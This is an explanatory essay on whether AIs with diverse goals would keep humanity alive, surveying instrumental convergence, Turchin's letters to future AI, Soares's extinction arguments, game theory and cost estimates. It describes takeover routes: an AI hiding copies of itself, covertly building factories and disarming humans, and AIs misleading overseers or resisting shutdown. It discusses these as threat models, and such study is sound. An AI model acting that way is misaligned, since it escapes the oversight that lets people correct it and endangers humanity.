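# Would many different AI goals favour keeping humanity alive? The case for survival as a shared interest

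## What does it mean for humanity's survival to serve many AI goals?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds any human at predicting, planning and reasoning. According to a well-known argument, building one would endanger humanity even if nobody gave it a hostile goal, because almost any goal would give it reasons to take the resources humans live on and to remove humans as a threat. A smaller and less tidy literature defends the opposing claim that a wide range of goals would also give an AI sufficient reason to keep humanity alive, and that humans and AIs with different goals could coordinate on that outcome. This claim has no settled name, so we call it the shared-interest thesis.

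Both sides rely on the difference between ends and means. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if it helps achieve a final goal, as when someone buys a train ticket to visit a friend.

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) states two theses about the goals of AIs. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so on this definition an extremely intelligent system could care only about the decimals of pi. The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom points out that it doesn't imply engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims would improve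 an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five such aims: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It places no value on survival itself, but it can't make paperclips once it is switched off, so it has an instrumental reason to resist being switched off. It doesn't value wealth itself either, but it can use steel, energy and computers to make more paperclips. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that humans are relevant to its plans both because their bodies are physical resources and because they might be threats.

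A paperclip maximiser is an example of an indifferent AI, one whose final goals give no weight, positive or negative, to what happens to humans. A misaligned AI is any AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended, so the term also covers AIs that care about humans a little or hate them. In an AI takeover, misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans. The shared-interest thesis is harder to defend for an indifferent AI than for one that values people for their own sake, which already has a reason to keep them alive.

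### Some reason, sufficient reason, nearly all goals

For a single goal G, the thesis compares two expectations:

expected achievement of G with humanity preserved > expected achievement of G with humanity destroyed

Humanity's survival serves a paperclip maximiser's goal if futures where it leaves people alive contain more paperclips on average than futures where it kills them. This can be true even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. Keeping humanity alive may therefore belong on Bostrom's list of widely useful means, alongside self-preservation and acquiring resources. The orthogonality thesis alone doesn't settle whether it does, because the thesis is about which goals an AI can have, not which means serve those goals.

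People who defend the thesis may mean any of three claims. The weakest is that many goals give an AI some reason to preserve humanity, which other reasons may outweigh. A stronger claim, the shared-interest thesis proper, is that for many goals the reasons to preserve humanity outweigh the reasons not to. The strongest extends this to nearly all goals.

An AI can have some reason to keep humanity alive without having sufficient reason, even if doing so would take little material. Suppose, for illustration, that sparing humanity would reduce a paperclip maximiser's future output by a billionth through lost material. Suppose too that living humans would bring a one-in-a-million risk of ending production altogether and a one-in-ten-million chance of saving it from some other disaster. The benefit is a hundred times the loss of material but only a tenth of the added risk, so the AI has some reason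 to spare humanity and, on balance, a stronger reason not to.

The claim that humanity's survival serves nearly all AI goals, rather than just many, is harder to support because there is no agreed way to count goals. Exceptions are also easy to construct. For example, an AI whose final goal is a universe without humans would find humans useful only temporarily, if at all.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the opposing view that humans are a liability to an agent trying to secure any goal, whether or not the agent dislikes them. If "liability" means only that every goal gives an agent some reason to get rid of humans, this is compatible with the weakest of the three claims above, and both may well be true. The disagreement is over whether those reasons outweigh the reasons to keep humans alive.

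An AI may not do what would best serve its goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that power would raise the chance of achieving a goal and the claim that agents will pursue power, which may be harder to establish. The paper uses this distinction against arguments for AI catastrophe, but it applies equally to arguments for survival, because an AI might have excellent reasons to spare humanity and overlook them, or act before considering them. Gallow, whose criticism *The Veto Variable* reports, argues from decision theory that randomly selected desires make certain choices somewhat likelier without guaranteeing them. He would not give better than even odds that an agent with such desires acts to promote her own survival. If instrumental reasoning predicts so little about self-preservation, a forecast that most AIs would protect another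 species needs a good deal of separate support.

### Four degrees of preservation

"Keeping humanity alive" covers four degrees of survival, which most people would judge very differently. At the lowest, an AI keeps stored minds or records, such as brain scans, genomes and libraries. At the second, it keeps a small living population. At the third, most people go on living on a habitable Earth. At the fourth, humanity also governs itself.

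An argument can support one degree of survival without supporting the next. For example, if humans matter because they carry information an AI might want later, a complete set of scans might be enough, with nobody left alive. In *Message to Any Future AI*, a long text addressed to an AI with unknown goals, Turchin (2021) asks as a fallback that an AI that has to kill humanity first freeze or at least scan people's brains, so that it can reconstruct them later. Turchin also compares the resources each degree would require. Records would take a few milligrams of storage material and a small group would take one space base, while sparing the Earth would mean forgoing a planet's worth of building material.

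*An appeal to AI superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) is an open letter asking a superintelligence to spare humanity. According to a reply on LessWrong with the same main title, some of the letter's arguments are valid reasons to keep some humans around, but nowhere near the present number. A single thriving colony would preserve option value (the value of keeping a choice open), which the letter appeals to, about as well as eight billion people would.

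Survival in large numbers also doesn't guarantee self-government. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) includes permanent disempowerment among the existential risks, and billions of people could survive that. An AI that keeps humans as a source of information, or to impress an onlooker, has no obvious need to let them run anything. An AI that wants them as trading partners who own property comes closer to the fourth degree, since both sides must be able to refuse a trade.

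None of the four degrees determines how good the survivors' lives would be. One commenter on the letter worried that such appeals swap a risk of extinction for a risk of vast suffering, because it is unclear whether any of the reasons given would encourage an AI to maintain lives worth living.

### When survival is a coordination problem

A coordination problem is a situation in which several parties could all do better by matching their choices but may fail to do so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that agents' objectives in real encounters are usually neither identical nor completely opposed, so they could all gain but may still end up in conflict. Whether humans and a misaligned AI face a coordination problem depends on the payoffs. The table below uses invented payoffs, with the humans' payoff first in each cell. Higher numbers are better.

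| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Humans attack** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides. A side that expects peace has no reason to attack, since it would get 3 instead of 4. But a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, getting 1 instead of 0. The game has two Nash equilibria, mutual peace and mutual attack, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Fear of being attacked is enough to lead both sides to attack.

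Let p be the probability that the other side keeps the peace. Keeping the peace then yields 4p on average, and attacking yields 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Keeping the peace is the better choice only if p is above one half. So two sides that both prefer peace will still fight out of fear if each gives the other only a 40% chance of keeping it.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a standoff between human authorities and an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human-level abilities) as such a game, with one peaceful and one violent equilibrium. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reports a similar proposal and explains that trust would be hard to establish at present because even developers cannot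 read an AI's goals, AIs have no reason to believe that humans are looking after AI welfare, and an AI has no recourse against humans who defect.

Agents don't reliably learn to reach the better outcome, either. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) simulated one-off stag hunts. Most pairings of human-like and AI agents settled on the high-reward equilibrium, but pairs of AI agents settled on the safe but worse one at every setting. These agents were learning programs choosing between two moves, so the result is weak evidence about a superintelligence.

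*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* notes that a model in which each party acts only once is also too simple. If the parties meet repeatedly, attacking now can deprive the attacker of peace later. How much this deters an AI depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values a gain one period later compared with the same gain now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 10 in the next period is worth 9 now.

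The table describes a different kind of problem if the AI gets 5, instead of 3, for attacking a humanity that keeps the peace. The AI then prefers to attack whatever humans do, humans do better to fight back, and both end up with 1 where they could have had 4. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* derives a similar condition, in which conflict is the only equilibrium once the AGI's net incentive to confront is no longer negative. Reassurance is useless in that case, and the parties would need something that changes the payoffs or binds the AI to its promises.

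A more drastic change removes the humans' power to affect the result. Bostrom uses the word singleton for a superintelligence that faces no significant rivals or opposition and can therefore set global policy alone. Whether humans attack or keep the peace makes no difference to a singleton, so the table shrinks to one row. This is no longer a coordination problem, because the AI alone chooses between more of G with humans alive and more of G with humans dead. The shared-interest thesis could still hold for a singleton, but it would need reasons other than human resistance.

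Coordination matters again if the AI has not yet won, if several AIs share power, or if the AI takes seriously the possibility of powerful agents it cannot see. Bostrom allowed for the last case, writing that uncertainty about other superintelligences complicated the convergent reasons in ways nobody yet fully understood, and that it might qualify his examples in important respects.

### Forty arguments addressed to an AI

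Much of the early case for a shared interest was written as messages to the AI itself. In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed a public promise that would leave a future rogue AI unsure whether its world was real or a simulation. On his blog page *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he called the idea a possible "last line of defense", listed six ways an AI could be immune to it, and judged the chance of success small but not negligible. Turchin recounts that J. Storrs Hall opened his book *Beyond AI* that same year with a letter urging future AIs to keep their consciences because these would help them cooperate with other AIs.

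Turchin gathered such attempts in the *Message* and added many arguments of his own. He entered version 0.7 for a prize in AI alignment (Turchin, 2017), and version 0.79, from September 2021, contains about 40 arguments. He wrote it mainly for what he calls a Young AI, one that has begun to improve itself and surpasses humans but is not yet superintelligent. He considers this the most dangerous kind, because it faces strong competition and humans may still try to switch it off. He includes weak arguments on purpose, hoping that at least one will work.

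The text sorts its messages into five types. The first explains why obedience, slow self-improvement and cooperation serve the AI's own goals; for instance, an AI that kills its makers can never check with them what they meant its goals to be. The second, which Turchin calls Easter eggs, aims to make the AI doubt what kind of reality it lives in. The third, "philosophical landmines", consists of problems with no known solution, included in the hope that a hostile AI will stall on them. Unlike the other types, these give the AI no reason to keep anyone alive. The fourth proposes acausal trade, in which parties that cannot communicate cooperate by each acting on its prediction of what the other would do. In this case, humans build the AI, and it repays them with kindness because they would not have built it otherwise. The fifth compares what humans could be worth to an AI, as workers, sources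 of information or goods to trade with aliens, with what it could make from their atoms.

Turchin sums up the case in an equation, given here in slightly plainer words:

U(preserving humans) = U(satisfying the owners of a simulation) + U(other uses of humans) + U(keeping acausal deals) − U(permanently ending risks from humans) − U(human atoms and habitat)

U stands for utility, the amount by which something advances the AI's goal. Turchin says that for humans to survive, the total must stay above zero at every moment of the AI's existence. This is a demanding condition because killing everyone is irreversible, so the total can't fall to zero even briefly. He also says the two negative terms are largest early on, when matter is scarce for the AI and humans can still threaten it.

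Turchin's boldest claim is that emulating benevolence is itself a convergent instrumental goal for any sufficiently advanced AI. He reasons that acting like a benevolent AI would take perhaps a millionth of its resources. If doing so raises its chance of survival by more than a millionth, an AI with almost any goal benefits. Turchin estimates that a millionth of a galaxy-spanning AI's resources would be the energy of 100,000 stars, a lavish amount for humans.

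The arithmetic is sound, but nobody can measure whether the gain in survival is above a millionth, and equally speculative dangers in leaving humans alive could cancel it. Turchin anticipates this objection and replies that an AI that spares humanity today can still kill it tomorrow, but cannot undo killing it. This is a good argument for waiting, but a much weaker one for preserving humanity permanently. A commenter on the 2023 letter illustrated this weakness by replying in the role of an indifferent AI, which would probably keep humans in some form until it knew they were no help, and which expected to find out.

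Turchin also treats his arguments as mostly independent and expects their small probabilities to add up. But many of them share an assumption. The arguments about simulators, watching aliens and God all work only if the AI gives weight to unlikely hypotheses about unseen observers, so an AI that ignores small probabilities will ignore all three. He replies that some of these probabilities are not small.

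The word "emulating" also matters, because an instrumental reason to preserve humanity lasts only as long as the circumstances that supply it. Turchin himself contrasts sincere benevolence with the kind an AI displays for practical reasons, which would stop as soon as nobody was checking. Bostrom had made the same point about instrumental good conduct in general, writing that an AI's behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to do better by destroying the human species.

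Turchin estimates that his message, or a more sophisticated one, would have about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer. That estimate is about persuasion, and the shared-interest thesis could be true even if no AI read the message. Turchin says a superintelligence would reach the same conclusions unaided, though possibly too late.

Later writers kept the letter form. The 2023 appeal by Miller and colleagues mostly assumes an AI that neither loves nor hates humans. In *Epistle to the successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) revised that appeal so that the request also covers the ecological conditions people need, which moves it toward the third degree of preservation. In an essay for human readers, *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller argued that humanity's best chance may be that even unaligned superintelligences see a practical benefit in preserving it. The essay calls the broader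 idea that AIs with different goals might converge on cooperating with each other and with humans "cooperative instrumental convergence". A footnote credits the paragraph on this idea entirely to ChatGPT-4, which Miller had asked for additional material.

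## Why would an indifferent superintelligence destroy humanity?

The letters to future AIs are meant to answer a view whose prominent defenders include Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares and Yudkowsky mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

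Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* gives the simplest version of the argument, for an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and all other sentient life. Soares says repeatedly in the comments that the post doesn't try to show AIs will be indifferent, which needs a separate argument. If Soares is right about such an AI, people would survive only under an AI that cared about them at least a little.

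### Taking the Sun and the biosphere too

An AI with almost any goal can do more if it has more energy, and living things store a good deal of it. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives figures of roughly 10⁸ joules of chemical energy per square metre of land and 10⁷ joules of sunlight per day on the same area. Soares also recalls a ratio of about ten to one, though he warns that he hasn't rechecked it. Burning everything alive on land would therefore give an AI, once, about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same ground.

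Soares argues that even a gain this small could matter to an AI capable of travelling to other stars, because an early boost in energy could speed up its thinking, engineering or space probes. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so an AI that sets off sooner can get to some that it would otherwise never reach.

An AI could kill everyone even if it left Earth alone and sought the far greater energy available elsewhere, because the largest nearby source is the Sun. If it built a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures the Sun's whole output, Earth would freeze.

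Soares also thinks the objection makes the wrong comparison. An indifferent AI doesn't have to choose between the Sun and the biosphere, because "it can just harvest both". It has a reason to harvest any source that meets this condition:

energy available from the source > energy needed to get at it

An indifferent AI would gain by harvesting the biosphere if the harvest yielded more energy than it used, however much energy the Sun provided. Suppose the biosphere yields 5 units of energy and harvesting it uses 2, while the Sun yields a billion. The AI still ends up 3 units better off by harvesting the biosphere as well. Larger sources may affect the order of work, since an AI with few machines would send them to the richest sources first, but that only delays the harvest on Earth.

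### A humanity that could build a rival

Soares thinks the AI would have a reason to kill humans even if Earth held nothing it could use. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a match for the first even though humans are not. According to *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to the 2025 book, a rival might destroy the AI or force it to share the universe's resources, which is a loss to any AI that could always use more resources to pursue its goals. The AI doesn't control when humans will build a rival, so it might have to act before it was ready. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a coalition of AIs, whose members would not want to divide their resources again to include a newcomer.

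The supplement also sketches how such an AI might proceed. It would avoid suspicion while hiding copies of itself where nobody would look. It would then build its own factories, at first by hiring people who would each do a small, innocent-looking job without knowing about the others. Once it no longer depended on human industry, it would take away humans' means of interfering, such as nuclear weapons. It would also prefer fast plans, because a slow plan leaves more time for something to go wrong. A plan with a 0.1% chance of failing in any given year has a nearly 10% chance of failing over a century, but only about a 0.002% chance over a week.

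Yudkowsky and Soares say a superintelligence would deal with rivals by either ending humanity's ability to build powerful AIs or becoming too strong for a new one to matter. People could survive either, but Soares argues that the AI would kill them because taking humans apart would be much simpler than running a surveillance system that catches every attempt to build a rival while "clever antagonists" try to evade it.

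A commenter on the post replied that several superintelligent guards per human, who could double as caretakers, would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep a human alive. If so, the threat from humans gives a securely established AI a strong reason to disarm and watch people, but a much weaker reason to kill them. The reply offers less reassurance about a young AI, which may have few machines to spare and little time. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who disputes much of the post in its comments, agrees that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but he thinks a very powerful AI could make itself safe from humans using a negligible share of its resources.

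### Heat and industrial waste

An AI could also kill everyone without making any plans about people. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs that don't care about us use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Christiano thinks it is much more plausible that we would die because the by-products of rapid industry wrecked the climate than because of a Dyson sphere.

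Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports the book's claim that waste heat or industrial by-products alone would make Earth uninhabitable. Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, and a planet loses heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine self-replicating, fusion-powered factories spreading across shallow sea floors. If these factories released as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, the planet would have to radiate twice as much as it does now, so its absolute temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. The average surface temperature would go from about 15°C to almost 70°C, even with no change in the atmosphere.

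An indifferent superintelligence would destroy humanity if protecting the human habitat slowed its industry and it had no reason to accept the delay. This holds even if humans contain nothing useful and pose no danger. *Book Review*, a largely favourable review on LessWrong, similarly lists not being able to overheat the Earth among the drawbacks of keeping humans around.

Soares calls humanity's destruction overdetermined, because the AI's demand for resources, its interest in removing rivals and the damage from its industry would each be enough to cause it. The argument therefore still holds if one of these reasons fails, but a single large enough reason to keep humans alive would outweigh all three together. How large it must be depends on how much the AI would gain from killing people, which Christiano guesses is between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Even a trillionth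 would be reason enough for an AI with no reason to spare humans, but if he is right, a very small reason to spare them would reverse the decision.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that an indifferent AI would have a reason to keep humans alive. They say a central point of the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Soares illustrates this with livestock. People keep cows because nobody yet knows how to turn the same material into something more useful, and if laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, the number of cows may collapse. The number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented, and most of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. Soares similarly expects a capable AI to trade with humans only until it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

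### What an agent does with a region it doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument about resources into mathematics. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. The agent also has a pool of resources, which may include energy, matter or technology. At every step it assigns resources to regions and chooses an action in each one. The resources determine which actions are possible, and the actions use up or produce resources. The agent's utility is a sum with one term per region:

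U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent knows how every action will turn out and picks a plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever its final state. We can suppose humans live in such a region.

The proofs rely on a "cheap lunch", a plan within one region that may need resources at the start but later replaces them and yields something new. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually return more energy than it took to make them. If an agent has a cheap lunch available in a region it is indifferent to, and doesn't need the starting resources elsewhere at the time, then at least one of its best plans extracts resources from that region. The result is modest, because another plan that leaves the region alone may be just as good.

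A stronger result holds if the extracted resources are useful. Let u be the most the agent can achieve in all other regions without them, and u* what it can achieve there with them. Let Δ be the largest difference that the state of the human region can make to the agent's utility. Then every best plan extracts resources from the human region if

u* − u > Δ

For an indifferent agent, Δ is zero, so any gain elsewhere is enough for it to extract resources. By the same inequality, an agent that cares somewhat about the region will still extract resources if it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose in the region.

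The Bit Universe is a toy example of how far an agent might go in extracting resources. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it but yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit. Suppose there are four regions of four bits each, all set to 0, and humans live in one of them. An agent that spares the human region can burn six of the other twelve bits and flip the remaining six, which gives it six 1s. If it burns the four human bits first, it can use that energy to flip four bits elsewhere, then burn four of the remaining eight and flip the last four, which gives it eight 1s. An agent that cared about the human region wouldn't leave it alone either. It would turn the bits there into 1s or burn them, regardless of how the inhabitants wanted them arranged.

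The theorems establish less than the example suggests. They guarantee that the agent won't ignore a useful region, but not that it will make the region unlivable. That depends on which use of the region yields the most resources, which the theorems don't determine. In the model, extraction means any action that yields new resources, so putting a solar panel on one roof or trading with the inhabitants would count. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent will trade when trade yields more than seizure, but they expect this to stop once the agent is much more powerful than humanity.

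The stronger theorem also requires u* to be greater than u. If an AI can achieve its goal completely without anything from Earth, the theorem doesn't apply to it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for an undivided universe, in the supplement, has a similar limit because it concerns preferences that nothing can fully satisfy.

Other gaps come from simplifications that the authors acknowledge. The model's agent knows how everything will turn out, so the model leaves out the value of keeping humans alive in case they prove useful later. The agent also stands outside its environment, which makes it awkward to represent anyone who might destroy it. The model therefore supports Soares's argument about resources but adds little to his argument about rivals.

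### The power to override

In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark starts from a threat that humans already pose, which is their power to change an AI's goal or switch the AI off. Most goals take time to achieve, and the AI has to keep running with the same goal until it is done. Let X be what the AI could expect to achieve if nobody ever used this power, v the probability that somebody does, and L the loss it expects in that case. The AI can then expect to achieve

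X − vL

If v rises and nothing else changes, the result falls, whether the AI's goal is to make paperclips or prove theorems. Clark says this is nearly true by definition, given all his conditions. The main condition is that the AI treats its goal as settled, meaning that it expects no benefit from being overridden. It doesn't think an override could show that its goal is wrong, or that humans would catch its mistakes in pursuing the right one.

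Wanting to be overridden less often does not by itself give an AI a reason to kill anyone. Clark compares four responses. The AI can comply and accept the risk of being overridden, make itself indispensable, influence people so that they are less likely to intervene, or remove them. Removing people would also cut off whatever they were supplying, such as electricity, hardware and maintenance.

As an illustration, suppose X is 100, v is 10% and L is 50, so an AI that complies can expect 95. If human industry is worth 20 to the AI, successful removal leaves it with 80, so it does better to comply. Suppose the AI later builds its own factories, and human industry is then worth only 1 to it. Successful removal now leaves it with 99. But if the attempt has a 10% chance of failing and leaving the AI with nothing, its expected result is 0.9 × 99, or about 89, and compliance is still better. Removal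 is the better choice only if the chance of failure is below about 4%. On Clark's argument, an AI therefore has a lasting reason to escape human control, but this becomes a reason to kill only when the AI is nearly self-sufficient and nearly certain to win.

Clark's most important result for the shared-interest thesis concerns AIs that do have a reason to keep humans alive. An AI whose goal really is human welfare would not destroy humanity, because that would defeat its goal. But without hurting anyone, it could still make humans less likely to override it. It might mislead its overseers about what it is doing, or arrange matters so that they keep a switch they will never use. Humans would then have authority over the AI in name only.

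An AI that cares about everyone's welfare may still manipulate the people who can override it, because they are a tiny part of the population. If 8,000 overseers act for 8 billion people, they are one in a million. An AI that adds up everyone's welfare will count the harm of manipulating them as a very small loss, and will accept it for a modest improvement elsewhere. Clark allows for two kinds of exception. The AI may treat manipulating people as forbidden, whatever the gain. Or its idea of welfare may include everyone's interest in living under a power they can hold to account, in which case capturing the overseers harms billions of people.

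The same gap appears when an AI values humans only as a means to its goals. An AI that needs human industry loses a great deal by killing everyone, but Clark points out that it loses little by locking out the operators. This need can therefore support the third degree of preservation, in which most people live on a habitable Earth, without supporting the fourth, in which they also govern themselves.

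The argument changes if the AI is uncertain what its goal should be, because being overridden may teach it something. It also changes if the AI is sure of its goal but expects to make mistakes, because it may want overseers who catch some of them. In both cases an override can help the AI more than it hinders it, which gives the AI a reason to leave humans able to intervene. For AIs uncertain of their goals, Clark relies on earlier research on off switches, which finds that deferring to humans is best if the AI judges its own uncertainty well and the humans decide rationally.

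This is the most promising exception for anyone who wants an AI to value human self-government, but it may not last. An AI that becomes much better than its overseers at its work needs them less to find its mistakes, and it has less need to ask them about its goal once it has learned what it wanted to know. Clark says it is contested how many AIs will treat their goals as settled.

### From useful power to catastrophe

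David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, from June 2026, is the strongest recent criticism of this line of thought. Thorstad separates the claim that power is useful to agents from the claim that they will pursue it. He thinks the case for catastrophe also needs a third claim, that many agents are likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

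The usual argument for this third claim is that developers will probably build misaligned AIs. Thorstad objects that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Catastrophe requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or has another goal that can overwhelm that concern. Thorstad doubts that training will produce such AIs, and notes that existing examples of learned goals going wrong often involve very simple systems. He also asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give every living human tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but a chat reply is weak evidence about what an AI would do with real power.

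Thorstad also criticises a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They proved that, for most ways of assigning values to outcomes, an agent does best by keeping more options open. In the simplest case, an agent can switch itself off or go on to any of three other end states. If we assign four different values to these four outcomes at random, the highest goes to an outcome other than shutdown three times out of four.

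Thorstad answers with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. He replaces the off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does nothing but count sheep. Dreamland now offers the most options, so by the same reasoning most agents should go there and stay. If that were true, developers would have an easy way to make AIs safe. But if an intelligent agent would avoid Dreamland because it is much like being switched off, then we can't predict much about what the agent will do by counting its options. He adds that training doesn't produce values at random, just as a person who helps an old woman across the road isn't lucky to have avoided robbing her, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help.

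These are good objections to a forecast that AIs will seek catastrophic power simply because power is useful, but they are much weaker against Soares's post. Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he cares about other people, whereas the AI in the post cares about nobody by definition. If it also pursues its goal competently, there is little reason to expect it not to do what would serve that goal. Thorstad's criticism applies instead to how likely training is to produce such an AI, a question Soares admits the post leaves aside.

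Thorstad leaves his reply to Benson-Tilsen and Soares to a longer version of the paper. His objection to counting arguments wouldn't apply to their theorems, which hold for each agent that meets the conditions, however common such agents are. But the theorems don't settle whether an indifferent AI would gain more from living people or from their atoms and habitat.

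## How much would sparing humanity cost an AI?

Earth is a large share of the resources a newly built AI could get hold of, but a tiny share of the billions of galaxies it might reach later. Estimates of how much an AI would give up by sparing humanity therefore vary enormously, depending on which total they are measured against. For an AI that always wants more and doesn't mind waiting, the right total is everything it could ever reach.

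Christiano's guess, in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, is between a billionth and a trillionth of this total. For comparison, he puts a trillionth of humanity's own resources at $100 a year, so a billionth would be $100,000 a year for all of humanity combined.

Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar figure in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. He expects that keeping people physically alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. He thinks this would reduce the resources AIs eventually have by "probably well less than one billionth".

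Both of them think an AI would mainly lose time by sparing humanity. An AI that wants people to survive can't let its factories overheat the planet, so it has to build more slowly or move its industry elsewhere first, and it sets out for other galaxies later than it could have.

### The price of a late start

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so even a signal sent at the speed of light can reach only galaxies within a certain distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. Its radius is now about 16.5 billion light-years, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies. Ord measures distances on a grid that stretches with space, so each galaxy keeps roughly the same position on it.

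On this grid the radius shrinks by about one light-year every year. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so a very small percentage loss of radius causes three times that percentage loss of volume. An AI that sets out t years late, where t is small compared with billions of years, therefore loses about this share of what it could have reached:

3t / 16,500,000,000

That is one part in 5.5 billion for each year, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. Counting galaxies gives an answer of the same size, since about 3 of the 20 billion slip out of reach each year. Losing whole galaxies may sound like a reason to hurry, but, as Ord argued in *The precipice* (2020), what matters is the loss relative to the total. At the rounded rate, delays cost the following:

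| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion |
| Five years | 1 in 1 billion |
| One million years | 1 in 5,000 |

Christiano's range therefore corresponds to delays of between two days and five years. His guess for keeping Earth livable, "more like a month than a year", is well within that range. Greenblatt's delays of a month and a year would mean losses of a sixtieth of a billionth and a fifth of a billionth, so his figure is right if his estimate of the delay is right.

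The length of the delay is the weakest part of the estimate. Neither of them calculates it, and Christiano says it depends on how AI progress unfolds. He finds MIRI's picture of extremely fast progress implausible, but thinks it would imply a delay of only hours or days. The faster an AI's industry can grow, the less time it loses by building somewhere other than Earth, so sparing humanity would delay an AI least under the view on which AI is most dangerous.

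In sparing humanity, an AI would lose far less from giving up material than from delay. Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, near the bottom of that range. An AI that never touched the Sun would give up one star. Each second of delay loses it thousands, so giving up the Sun is no greater a loss than starting a fraction of a millisecond late.

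This comparison assumes the AI can start without the Sun. According to *on eating the sun*, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and the next star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light-years away. If an AI had to go there before it could build anything large, the trip would delay it by more than four years even at the speed of light, a loss of nearly a billionth. But people need only a little of the Sun's light, and the AI could use the rest.

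Ord's figure for the loss from delay depends on the standard model of cosmology. If the expansion of the universe isn't accelerating, an AI that starts late may lose much less. The proportion lost is about the same for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Ord also leaves out other civilisations. If an AI's territory ended half a billion light-years away, where it met a rival's, each light-year lost at the border would be about 33 times as large a share of the total as in Ord's calculation.

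Stars also keep burning while the AI waits. Ord thinks this hardly matters if the AI can release the energy locked in matter, for example by dropping the matter into black holes. If the AI could use only starlight, the loss from waiting would rise by about half, because a star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so each year of delay wastes one ten-billionth of its light.

Waiting can also be useful. By Ord's arithmetic, a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster. An AI that would have spent the month improving its probes anyway may lose nothing by sparing humanity, as long as sparing humanity doesn't slow the research too.

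### Scans, shelters and a whole planet

How much the AI gives up also depends on what it preserves. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their minds that run on computers) would use about a trillionth of all resources, and perhaps less. The AI would lose the same share from a delay of less than two days. However, he counts uploading as death if the person wouldn't accept it on reflection.

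Keeping people physically alive in a shelter would take more resources, and the AI might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere around them. Turchin bases his estimate of the material needed on the International Space Station, which weighs about 300 tons and supports six people, or 50 tons each. He assumes that an AI could manage with 10 tons per person, so a habitat for everyone would weigh about 100 billion tons. Earth weighs 60 billion times as much and makes up, by his count, half of the solid material easily available in the inner solar system. The habitat would take less than one part in 100 billion of that material.

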